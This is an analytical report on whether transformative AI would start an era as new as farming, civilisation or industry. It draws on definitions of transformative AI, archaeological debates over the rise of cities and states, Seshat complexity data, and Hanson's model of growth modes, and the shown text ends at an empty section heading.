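# Whether transformative AI would begin an era as new as civilisation was

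## What the claim says and what would count as a new era

Some economists, philosophers and technologists believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or the copying of human minds into computers, would begin a new era of human history. They compare this change with the spread of farming, the rise of civilisation, and the Industrial Revolution. Civilisation here means societies with cities, states, specialised work and usually writing, and the word implies no judgement of worth.

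The economist Robin Hanson makes the strongest form of the claim. He expects the next era to differ from the industrial era as much as the industrial era differs from those before it. He counts three great changes in the last few million years (the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry) and observes that each time, the people who took up the new way of life soon displaced those who kept to the old one. Habits and values changed too. Many beliefs farmers held about slavery, war and marriage repel people today, so Hanson expects future people to hold attitudes that anyone now living would find strange and often wrong. He does not promise that their world would be better. His claim covers wealth, power and morals, and evidence for one part, such as growth, does not automatically support the others.

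The earlier changes date roughly as follows.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| From about 10,000 BCE | Farming and herding begin in south-west Asia, and later start independently in several other regions |
| About 3500 BCE | The first cities grow in southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq |
| About 3300 BCE | Scribes there begin to write on clay, mostly to keep accounts |
| By about 3000 BCE | States rule in Mesopotamia and Egypt |
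| About 1760 to 1840 CE | Industry transforms Britain and begins to spread abroad |

The first cities appeared more than six thousand years after the first farmers, but Hanson counts farming and civilisation as a single step. Archaeologists disagree about how abruptly civilisation began. None of these changes was quick compared with a human lifetime. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter from a book on the philosophy of progress, Crawford says that farming spread at about one kilometre a year and that horses still pulled most ploughs and carriages two centuries after the first steam engines.

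### What "transformative AI" means

The usual name for AI on this scale, "transformative AI", comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. When its staff assessed a cause, they asked whether anything in it could compare with the most significant developments in history. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) answered that AI could. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He chose those two events because he believed both had made "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". Since two such changes had happened in about ten thousand years, one of them in the last three hundred, he concluded only that nobody should dismiss another as unprecedented.

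Karnofsky saw that this wording left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI counts as transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of this size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people.
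- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Of the three descriptions, only the one about jobs and wages does not depend on the historical comparison. Karnofsky conceded that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. He wanted "transformative AI" to require less than "artificial general intelligence", meaning a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can. An AI that excelled at research and little else might qualify, and it would not need anything like human consciousness.

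Three years later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition took it to mean something much smaller. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually refers to a far more modest change. To show what he and his colleagues had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The rise after the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than any change around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. The charts make a good case that industry was exceptional, but they don't cover the rise of farming, which Muehlhauser left out because most of it came before written records. For the same reason, they can hardly measure what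 changed when the first cities and states appeared.

The weaker reading is still in use despite his correction. For example, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to the Industrial Revolution and then describes a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for a technology, such as electricity, that spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, compared the definitions in use to clear up confusion and found some of them circular. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, had written in 2018 of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without explaining what makes a change radical. Karnofsky's definition avoids this problem by comparing AI's effects to past changes. Even so, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it far from obvious what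 "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" would mean in practice. They proposed separating transformative AI from *radically* transformative AI, and in a later version they added a narrower level below both.

| Level | What changes | Past parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain of society, in a way that people could not in practice undo | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, again with no practical way back | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
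| Radically transformative | As above, and so extreme that measures of human progress shift radically or trends that seemed irreversible turn round | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", and this report uses his sense from here on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also noticed that the top level of their scheme is the only one without a single technology as its parallel. Steam power is a candidate for the Industrial Revolution, but historians disagree about how much it mattered by itself, and clusters of technologies seem to have produced the change together. AI may already be such a cluster, since one underlying method yields language systems, vision systems and robots.

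Economists have since adopted the term and defined it more strictly, in different ways. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require total-factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) to grow at least three to five times as fast as it has historically. Their own *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* treats growth as one of nine challenges, alongside others such as decision-making power and human well-being, so they evidently do not think the subject is only about growth. The editors of a volume of essays on the topic, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), require a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in much less time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) goes further and requires machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, while noting that no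 such transformation has happened yet.

Mind uploading, or brain emulation, means running a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain so that it thinks and acts as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain, but Hanson guesses that such copies will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale.

### Faster, larger, different in kind

These definitions disagree partly because a "break" in history can mean three things.

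The claim can mean that economic growth gets faster. On Crawford's figures, the world economy grew by less than a hundredth of one per cent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of one per cent in the agricultural age and by a few per cent in the industrial age. He reasons that a fourth age on the same pattern would bring sustained growth of ten per cent or more. At 3 per cent a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 10 per cent in about seven. Researchers dispute whether past growth really rose in steps like these, as it does in Hanson's growth model. The rate of growth is also separate from how quickly a change arrives. Farming raised the rate but took thousands of years to spread.

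A break can also be *larger*, meaning that the world ends up further from where it started, whatever the pace. An economy that grows by a steady 2 per cent a year for two centuries finishes more than fifty times its original size without its growth rate ever rising. World output grew by a much larger multiple in the eighty years after 1940 than in the eighty years after 1760, yet most histories place the great break at the earlier date. People evidently do not decide when a new era began by the size of the change alone.

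A change seems to count as a new era when people believe it made society *different in kind*, with features that more of the old way of life would never have produced. Karnofsky later moved towards this sense. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he described the technology as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future" and added the emergence of humans to his list of past examples. His earlier mention of surveillance shows why the senses need to be kept separate. A government that could watch everyone all the time and could never be removed might preside over a new kind of society while its economy did not grow. Output could also triple without creating a new kind of society, if people bought three times as much of what they buy now.

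People can call almost anything qualitatively different. Explicit criteria help, but they do not settle the argument. *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* denies that a fourth industrial revolution exists. It says any industrial revolution must include a technological revolution, a transformation of the way people work, a fundamental change in workplace relations, new forms of community, and worldwide social and economic change. The second and third industrial revolutions meet those criteria, but on Muehlhauser's charts they are minor next to the first. Both results can be right, because the criteria concern the kind of change, while the charts measure its size.

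### Four tests for a difference in kind

A change is a candidate for a new era, in the sense of a difference in kind, if it brings

- a new way of storing and passing on information,
- a new kind of actor,
- the removal of a limit that held throughout the previous era, and
- practical irreversibility.

The set as a whole is this report's own, though other writers suggested its parts. It is meant to make disagreements specific, and it has no threshold that a change must meet to count as a new era.

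The test for information is modelled on writing. In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) list turning points from the control of fire to the internet, and they credit writing with letting people preserve knowledge across generations, codify laws and administer governments. A technology that only increased storage would not pass the test. The switch to digital media is the hard case. Hilbert reports that less than 1 per cent of the world's technologically stored information was digital in the late 1980s and more than 99 per cent by 2012. A digital letter that somebody still has to open and read looks like an old method in a new medium. A program is a stronger candidate, because a computer can act on what it stores without a person reading it first.

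The state is the obvious precedent for a new kind of actor, as an organisation that taxes, commands and outlives its rulers. The candidates now are AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that AI can take part in preparing, carrying out and checking economic action, where earlier technology only made the people doing so more productive. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* highlights a chapter by Hadfield and Koh on markets full of autonomous agents, which might escape regulations designed with human psychology in mind. The test needs a cut-off, because even a vending machine can complete a sale without a person operating it. A reasonable cut-off is that others have to deal with the new actor as a party in its own right, one that pursues aims over time and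 makes agreements.

Crawford's account of the ages suggests judging a new era by whether it lifts a limit on production. Land limited production in the agricultural age, until industry lifted that limit. Labour and capital drive production now, and AI might leave capital as the only driver. Agrawal and colleagues likewise describe a shift from an economy limited by human intelligence to one in which intelligence is abundant. But writers disagree about which limit industry lifted. Komlos's *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap* identifies it as the tendency of population to grow until it eats up any gain in output. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* points to muscle power instead. These may be two descriptions of one limit, since coal did work that would otherwise have needed land to feed horses and grow firewood. The disagreement is also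 a warning that, with hindsight, a determined historian can find some limit that any invention removed.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat irreversibility as the core of any transformative change, but it is a weak test by itself. One of their examples of lock-in, a state of affairs that has become nearly impossible to change, is the QWERTY keyboard, which no one considers the start of a new era. Irreversibility is also hard to judge while a change is under way. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been nearly certain by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen.

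### The telegraph as a trial run

The electric telegraph is a useful test case because it changed so much. Samuel Morse opened his line from Washington to Baltimore in 1844. In 1866 a lasting transatlantic cable cut the time news took to cross the ocean from about ten days by steamship to minutes. Prices in distant markets moved closer together, and news agencies and railways reorganised their work around the telegraph.

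The telegraph falls short on information. Clerks sent written messages in a code that stood for letters, and clerks at the other end wrote them down again, so knowledge was still kept on paper and in people's heads. The telegraph also produced no new kind of actor, since telegraph companies were large firms and firms were already familiar. The change does pass the test of irreversibility, because no society that came to rely on instant messages has gone back to waiting for the post, even though telegrams have almost disappeared.

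The test of limits is the hardest to apply to the telegraph. For thousands of years a detailed message could travel no faster than the person or animal carrying it, with small exceptions such as the French semaphore towers of the 1790s. The telegraph removed that limit, so it passes the test if the test is read literally. But the limit did not determine how many people a society could feed or how much it could make, and Britain had conquered most of India before any cable reached it. The test therefore has to apply only to limits on population or production. The telegraph then counts as a broad and lasting change within an era that had already begun, which is close to how Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify electricity.

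## How sharp a break the origin of civilisation was

People who compare AI with the rise of civilisation assume that civilisation broke with what came before. A Mesopotamian city of 3000 BCE differed enormously from a farming village of 7000 BCE, but four thousand years separate them. The change could have come as one connected step or as a long series of small ones, some of which people later reversed.

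### Childe's urban revolution

The classic case for a break comes from V. Gordon Childe's *The Urban Revolution* (1950). *V. Gordon Childe and the Urban Revolution*, a later study of its influence, counts it among the most cited papers by any archaeologist. Childe used "revolution" to mean the culmination of a slow change in how people made their living and organised themselves, together with a rise in population steep enough to show as a bend in a graph. He was thinking of the Industrial Revolution in England, where the records show such a bend. He had no population statistics for the urban revolution, so he inferred the bend from the size of settlements.

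Childe's explanation starts with food. A Neolithic village typically held 200 to 400 people. Farmers without carts had to live within walking distance of their fields, much of the land lay fallow, and the harvest was too small to feed anyone who did not help produce it. About five thousand years ago, irrigation along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus yielded a larger surplus, which boats, carts and pack animals could carry to a few centres. The first cities were ten times the size of any Neolithic village Childe knew of. He estimated that the Sumerian cities, in southern Mesopotamia, had 7,000 to 20,000 people each.

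He listed ten features that set even the earliest cities apart from villages:

1. They were larger and more densely populated than any earlier settlement.
2. Some residents worked full time as craftsmen, merchants, transport workers, officials or priests, and grew no food.
3. Farmers handed over their small surpluses as tithe or tax to a god or a divine king.
4. Monumental public buildings displayed the wealth that this brought together.
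5. A ruling class of priests, commanders and officials took a large share and did no manual work.
6. Administrators invented writing and numerals to keep track of revenue.
7. Clerks developed arithmetic, geometry and astronomy, and with them a calendar.
8. Full-time artists worked in sophisticated styles, different in each civilisation.
9. Cities regularly imported raw materials over long distances.
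10. People belonged to the community because they lived there, not because they were kin, and a state protected them.

The case is weaker than the length of the list suggests. Most of the items are ways of collecting, recording or spending the same surplus, so one would expect them to appear together once the surplus was big enough.

The Maya built cities and had writing, but they had no metalworking, ploughs, wheels or sailing boats, and they farmed much as Neolithic Europeans had. To include them, Childe had to leave all those technologies out of his definition, which is why the list is mainly about organisation. He also noticed how little changed for most people. Egyptian peasants went on farming with stone and wooden tools even though their rulers had metal.

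### Graeber and Wengrow's objections

Archaeologists have since largely given up the idea that farming, settled life and inequality arrived together. Ian Morris (2022) summarises the newer evidence in *Stop making sense*. Domesticated plants took about three thousand years, from 9500 to 6500 BCE, to go from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent of what archaeologists find at Near Eastern sites, and people regularly drifted back towards wild food along the way. Some groups settled down long before they farmed. There is little sign of institutional inequality in the region before about 5500 BCE.

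The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow used findings like these in their bestseller *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) to attack the idea that societies advance in stages from equal foraging bands to unequal states. They suggest that early cultivators tried farming and felt free to give it up. Hierarchy came and went too. In the nineteenth century the Cheyenne and other peoples of the North American Great Plains spent most of the year in small bands without chiefs. For the autumn bison hunt they appointed chiefs and a police force, which could whip offenders and kill those who resisted. Graeber and Wengrow argue that if hierarchy were a stage of evolution, the Cheyenne would have entered and left that stage every year.

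Graeber and Wengrow also point to large settlements with no clear sign of kings, among them early Uruk in Mesopotamia, the Indus cities, Teotihuacan in Mexico and the Trypillia "mega-sites" of Ukraine. Cahokia, a city on the Mississippi, had about 15,000 inhabitants at its height and none by about 1400 CE. They think its subjects walked away from violent rulers. If they are right, the rise of the state was not a single step, and it would do badly on the test of irreversibility.

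Morris accepts most of their facts but disputes their conclusions. He compares the Plains hunts with those of the Shoshone, who appointed "rabbit bosses" to run large drives. The bosses had power only over willing followers, and they lost it when the drives ended, because the land could not feed so many people together for the rest of the year. The comparison fits the Cheyenne less well because of the powers their police had. But neither the Shoshone nor the Cheyenne had the surplus that kept officials in office all year in the cities Childe described.

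Morris accepts the examples of cities without kings but denies that such cities were common. Most ancient cities had palaces or rich tombs for their rulers, and nobody knows why a few had neither. The archaeologist Michael E. Smith (2022), in *Early Cities in The Dawn of Everything*, doubts that the Trypillia sites count as examples. A city is usually defined either as a settlement with a large, dense and socially varied population or as one that does things for the surrounding region that villages cannot, and he thinks the Trypillia sites fit neither definition. He also finds the evidence for their equality weak, because Graeber and Wengrow rely on an analogy with a single group of Basque villages. He complains, too, that they ignore the archaeologists who think Teotihuacan had autocratic rulers.

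Smith does not conclude that they are wrong. He treats one of their main claims, that cities came before states, as familiar, because Justin Jennings had already argued it from more cases in *Killing Civilization* (2016). This concedes a point to critics of Childe's list, which included both cities and states.

Smith takes a firmer position on the effect of population size. Graeber and Wengrow play down its influence on how people organise themselves, and Smith offers Burning Man, a festival run on anarchist lines, as a counterexample. In 1996 about 8,000 people camped there at more than three times the density of Manhattan, and the organisers decided they needed a planned layout, regulations and teams of enforcers. One festival proves little about Uruk, whose founders had no earlier cities to copy, but Smith can also cite a large body of urban research that supports his view.

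The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee argued in 2010 that societies have seldom vanished along with the people who lived in them. They prefer the term resilience, since people usually carried on under other arrangements. Morris adds that societies left to themselves after a collapse tended to rebuild complex institutions within a few centuries. He suspects that North Americans would have done so too, though European conquest and disease make it impossible to know. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* likewise reports that, in statistical comparisons of many societies, scale and complexity sometimes fell but more often rose. Individual states were much easier to undo than the trend towards states.

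Morris's best objection is to Graeber and Wengrow's method, since they never say how many exceptions it would take to refute the standard story. He prefers to measure, and dates the first year-round settlements above various sizes as follows.

| Inhabitants | First known settlements | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Beidha, Basta, Çatalhöyük (Near East) | 7000 BCE |
| 10,000 | Uruk and others in the Near East, Trypillia sites in Ukraine | 3500 BCE |
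| 100,000 | Nineveh | 700 BCE |
| 1 million | Rome | 50 BCE |
| 10 million | New York, London and others | Early 20th century CE |

Size alone does not single out the first cities as a break. The tenfold increase in size that led to them took about 3,500 years, while the tenfold increase from Nineveh to Rome took about 650. A case for a break has to rest on many features changing together, and researchers need comparable data on many societies to check whether they did.

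### One dimension of complexity

Seshat is the most ambitious attempt to supply such data. It is a database that codes the features of hundreds of past polities (independent political units, from villages to empires). Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the version most relevant to this question in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, and they describe how that version was built in the *Supplementary Information*.

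The compilers picked 30 areas of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres, three from each of ten world regions: one where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. For each century with good enough evidence, they coded the polity that controlled the area. Iceland, for example, supplies four observations: the Commonwealth in 1000, 1100 and 1200 CE, and the Danish kingdom in 1300. The sample's 414 observations start in the Neolithic and stop before local industrialisation. Where evidence was missing or experts disagreed, the compilers drew plausible values at random, repeating this 20 times to see how much the guesses affected the results.

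Peter Turchin and colleagues published the first major analysis of this sample in 2018. They selected 51 of more than 1,500 variables that they thought archaeologists could code reliably, and combined them into nine characteristics. Four concern scale (population, territory, the size of the largest settlement and the number of levels in the hierarchy). The others are government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

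They then applied principal component analysis, a method for checking whether a few combined scores can capture most of the variation in many measurements. Suppose someone records the height, arm length and shoe size of a thousand adults. Taller people mostly have longer arms and bigger feet, so a single score for overall size would capture most of the differences between people. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the measurements that varies most across cases. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

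Shin and colleagues report that the first component captured 77 per cent of the variation, compared with the 11 per cent or so expected if the nine characteristics were unrelated. All nine counted towards it about equally, with weights from 0.80 for money to 0.93 for population. Polities' scores on this component almost always rose over time. Turchin's team concluded that societies in very different parts of the world had developed along much the same path. On this reading, civilisation looks like a matter of degree, with villages and empires at different points on the same scale.

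A first component that captures 77 per cent of the variation shows that the characteristics go together, but it doesn't show whether societies changed gradually. If someone measured the children in a nursery and the soldiers in a barracks, a single score for size would capture nearly all the differences in their measurements, even though hardly anyone would fall in the middle. Evidence of gradual change would have to come from how societies are spread out along the component.

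### The two humps

Observations bunch around two scores on the main dimension, where zero is the sample average. Those around −4 are of small, mostly early polities, and those around 2 are of large, mostly later ones. Turchin's team had noticed this and offered it as tentative support for two main clusters.

Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, looked for the clusters directly. They filled the gaps in Seshat by a different method, kept 271 societies with good enough coverage, and ran a clustering algorithm, which groups cases so that each resembles its own group more than the others. Two broad types fitted the data as well as five narrower ones.

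In the five-group version, two groups are of the simpler type, two are of the more complex type, and one lies between them. The early Roman kingdom is typical of the middle group. Societies never stayed in that group for more than about 200 to 500 years, but they could stay in the others for millennia. Most societies that left the simpler type never returned to it. Writing was almost universal in the middle and more complex groups and largely absent from the simpler ones. This looks much like a break, with a transition of a few centuries between long stable periods.

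Miranda and Freeman's significance test is weak evidence that societies fall into distinct groups. They scored how cleanly the groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1 and got 0.18, which only 3.9 per cent of 540 random datasets exceeded. But they filled each column of those datasets separately, so a made-up society's population was unrelated to its hierarchy or writing. Real societies would probably score higher than such data even if they lay along a smooth gradient, so the test rules out only the absence of any pattern. A 2018 study by Peter Peregrine provides better evidence, because it found two similar clusters in a different database.

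Shin and colleagues think the humps are a statistical artefact. They tested this with a simulation in which regions enter the record at different dates and levels, then drift upwards under the same fixed odds. To estimate those odds, they divided the main dimension into ten bins and counted how often real regions moved from one bin to another in 500 years. The simulation produced two humps much like the real ones, even though it did not treat simple and complex societies as separate types. When the simulated regions started at all levels equally often, the lower hump shrank. Seshat's coverage of most regions begins when their societies were still small, which alone concentrates observations at the low end.

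They call this conclusion tentative and could not rule out that something keeps large societies in the upper hump. Their result is also compatible with part of Miranda and Freeman's account. Two humps can arise without two stable types of society, so the humps by themselves are poor evidence of a break. But societies may still have crossed the middle quickly, since Shin and colleagues also saw regions move rapidly from the lower cluster to the upper one.

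Other data favour a gradient, at least in size. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* (Hamilton, Walker and colleagues, 2020) used a separate catalogue of 1,121 traditional societies, which anthropologists had sorted by the number of levels of authority. On average, each extra level came with about four times the population and twice the territory. The largest jump, between the second level and the third, was about sevenfold. The levels overlap so much that many large populations had simpler politics than smaller ones.

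In *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) likewise fit one smooth curve to hundreds of polities. On this curve, complexity rises as the sixth root of population, so a polity with a thousand times as many people would be only about three times as complex on their measure.

### Size, then records, then size again

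Shin and colleagues' main finding concerns the second component, which Turchin's team had set aside because it captures only 6 per cent of the variation. Writing, money and texts raise a polity's score on this component most, while territory, population and the size of the largest settlement lower it, so a polity scores high if it has a lot of writing and money for its size.

The average score on this second dimension falls, rises and falls again from the smallest polities to the largest, because size and record-keeping did not always grow in step. Among the simplest polities, size grows faster than record-keeping. From a score of about −2.5 on the main dimension, writing, texts and money grow faster than size, and from about −0.5, size again grows faster. Shin and colleagues call these turning points the scale threshold and the information threshold. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert (2022), in *Social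 Scale and Collective Computation*, worked out what polities near each threshold looked like.

| | Scale threshold | Information threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the main dimension | About −2.5 | About −0.5 |
| Median population of the polity | 22,750 | 87,000 |
| Median population of its largest settlement | 5,400 | 7,000 |
| Example | Iceland, 1000 CE | Latium (the region around Rome), 700 BCE |
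| What grows faster afterwards | Writing, texts and money | Size |

The medians hide a wide spread. The mean population near the information threshold is about 300,000, more than three times the median.

The Kansai region of Japan shows how quickly a society could move past the second threshold. It scored −0.57 in 400 CE, 0.20 in 500 and 1.64 in 600. By then it had a palace, a national treasury, a formal law code, and a script and tax policies based on Chinese models. But the Japanese borrowed much of this from a neighbour that had already developed it, which the first civilisations could not do.

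The proposed explanation is that writing needs scribes, and eventually schools and archives, and a small society gains too little from writing to justify supporting them. Iceland's assembly adopted Christianity in about 1000 CE under laws that nobody wrote down until about a century later. A larger polity that relies on memory and messengers may be unable to manage further growth until it has better records.

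Shin and colleagues describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous frontiers", which puts their view somewhere between a gradient and a break. Societies kept moving along one main path, but the path changed direction twice. Childe's revolution was also a bend in a curve, in his case the curve of population over time.

The finding is fragile because it rests on averages and on the researchers' reading of graphs, and because the dates at which regions enter Seshat strongly affect the results below the first threshold. Kohler and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, call the model tentative and treat it more as a source of questions than as an established result. Nobody had yet tested whether polities near the first threshold grow more slowly until they acquire writing and faster afterwards, which they consider a more powerful test. Laura Ellyson tested a related prediction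 about what drives the growth of hierarchy at each stage and found that it clearly fit only the smallest polities.

### The Americas and other misfits

Only six of the 30 areas are in the Americas, and most of them never reached the first threshold. Cahokia came close in about 1200 CE. Only Cuzco, the Inca capital, passed the second threshold, with very low scores for record-keeping. The Americas had no animals that could carry a rider, and only the Andes had any that could carry a useful load. Shin and colleagues suspect that this made it hard for polities to expand, so few grew large enough to need writing.

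The Inca result may partly reflect how the data were coded. The Inca kept records on khipu, sets of knotted cords. The archaeologist Steven Wernke argues that Seshat's scheme undervalues khipu because it assumes that written signs stand for the sounds of speech. He thinks the Inca would fit the pattern much better if the coders had given khipu proper weight.

The Maya, whom the sample leaves out along with Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, are a harder case. Their polities were small and highly literate, a combination Shin and colleagues did not find in their data. Kohler and colleagues reply that the relevant population may be the whole network of interacting Maya cities, and they argue the same for the city-states of ancient Greece. This is plausible for both, but if researchers may enlarge the unit whenever a polity looks too small for its writing, hardly any case could count against the thresholds.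 Gary Feinman and David Carballo compared 30 cases from Mesoamerica and found only a weak link between size and writing, most of it due to the Aztec capital. They also identified four surges in scale there, each preceded or accompanied by new means of communication, whereas the model has only two thresholds.

The Trypillia sites have the opposite mismatch. Some held up to about 15,000 people, more than most of the largest settlements near the scale threshold, yet their inhabitants had no writing or money. The sites lasted from about 4100 to 3600 BCE and then collapsed.

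### How far to trust the data

Seshat has a troubled record in handling missing evidence, which matters here. In 2019 several of its founders reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, critics then showed that most of the relevant data were missing and that the team had recorded the gaps as evidence of absence. When the critics used only observed data, the result reversed. The journal retracted the paper in 2021.

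The studies of complexity fill gaps with estimates instead, so they avoid that mistake, but they have the most gaps for early polities, where a break would have to show. Historians have also objected to how Seshat divides the past into periods and to its use of research assistants for much of the coding. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended the database against those criticisms in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*.

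The studies also share most of their evidence. Turchin's team, Miranda and Freeman, and Shin and colleagues all analysed versions of the same database, with the same 51 variables, so their agreement that large societies have many features in common should be treated as roughly one finding. The variables were chosen with pre-modern polities in mind, and a society that already has written records, coinage and a bureaucracy has little room left to score higher. Some of the apparent similarity among large states may come from this limit on scores.

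### What the comparison can assume

A comparison with AI can safely assume that societies at the start and end of the process differed greatly. People in literate states lived under institutions that no Neolithic village had, and although particular states often fell, regions that reached this level seldom lost it permanently. A gradual change can still be momentous. Turchin's team found the single dimension of social complexity, but in *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) he calls the whole shift a "Major Evolutionary Transition", as important as the appearance of multicellular life.

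Even the rapid transitions in these data took about two to five centuries, and they came after thousands of years of farming. If AI remade society within a few decades, that would be much faster than the rise of civilisation, so anyone who predicts it needs separate evidence for the speed.

The comparison also cannot assume that one feature of civilisation guarantees the rest. The Maya had writing in small polities, the Inca ran an empire without money, and the Trypillia sites grew large with neither writing nor money. So even if AI turned out to resemble writing, it would not necessarily produce something like the state. If Shin and colleagues are right, societies usually grew large first, took up writing to cope with their size, and only then grew much larger. Writing would then be a response to a change already under way as well as a cause of further growth.

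## Whether economic growth has moved in steps

Seshat's records stop where industry begins. Economists compare foraging, farming and industry using estimates of world product, which is everything the human economy produces in a year. World product grows far faster now than it did in 10,000 BCE, but economists disagree about how growth sped up. Hanson thinks the economy passed through a few growth modes, long periods in which world product doubles at a roughly constant pace, and jumped from each to a faster one. The rival view is that growth has been hyperbolic, meaning that its percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger, so that the curve heads to infinity at a finite date. If Hanson is right, industry was a new start and there could be another, whereas on the rival view industry continued an acceleration that was already under way.

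### Hanson's three modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to 54 estimates of world product, the earliest for two million BCE. It measures world product by the number of people the output could have kept alive at subsistence level.

Few of the 54 points are measurements of output. Most come from the economist Brad De Long, who explained his method in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998). He multiplied population figures from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by income per person. For income, he relied on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, which went back only to 1820. Between then and the Second World War, world population grew faster when average income was higher, by one percentage point a year for each extra $1,165. De Long assumed that the same relation held in earlier times and used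 it to calculate income from population growth. Of his 56 dates, 38 fall before 1820, so about two-thirds of his output figures are derived from population data.

De Long also multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four, a figure he chose "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for new kinds of goods. World product grew about 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with this allowance, and 59-fold without it. Hanson used the series with the allowance and replaced De Long's oldest population figures with two newer ones.

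His preferred fit has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it overtook the previous mode | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in world product due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | About 150 times | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | About 250 times | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | About 140 times | More than 590-fold by 2000 |

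The first speed-up compares growth in the hunting era with the earlier growth of animal brains. Over the last 550 million years, the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. Hanson treats this as the growth mode before hunting, though he grants that brain size is not directly comparable with world product.

These figures come from the revision of 3 May 2000. Hanson issued a substantially revised version that October, and the paper's later abstract keeps the main results, describing three modes that each multiplied world product by a few hundred and ran about a hundred times faster than the one before. In the May text Hanson calls a dramatic change likely, but in the later abstract he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

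Hanson suggests that faster growth did not begin earlier because a new mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. He also looked for activities that were already growing at an industrial pace before industry dominated the economy, and found one in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double.

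### How one mode gives way to the next

If the old and new economies merely existed side by side, world product would be their sum. Hanson wanted to allow for faster and slower transitions, so he combined them with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and a controls how they interact. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, the total is almost exactly the larger of the two, so growth switches abruptly as the new mode overtakes the old. When a is close to 0, both modes affect the total even if one is tiny, and the transition drags on.

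The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates. If x is the size of the old mode and y is the size of the new one, the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). For example, when the old mode is ten times larger than the new, with x at 10 and y at 1, the new mode's weight is 1 / (10^a + 1).

- For the change to farming, Hanson's fit gives a = 2.4. Ten to the power 2.4 is about 251, so the new mode's weight is 1/252, or about 0.4 per cent.
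- For the change to industry, it gives a = 0.094. Ten to the power 0.094 is about 1.24, so the weight is 1/2.24, or about 45 per cent.

Farming therefore had almost no effect on overall growth until it was nearly as large as hunting, and then it took over quickly. Industry raised overall growth while it was still a small fraction of the size of the farming economy. Hanson finds this difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

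"Quickly" here is relative to the new mode's doubling time. On the fitted figures, farming's weight went from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, which is less than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight reached 10 per cent in about 1806 and would not reach 90 per cent until about 2234, which is a much shorter time but nearly seventy industrial doublings. So in the model that people cite for growth in steps, the Industrial Revolution is a gradual transition that is only half complete. Hanson concedes the awkward result that much of today's non-farming economy has to count as part of the "old" mode.

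### From two weeks to four years

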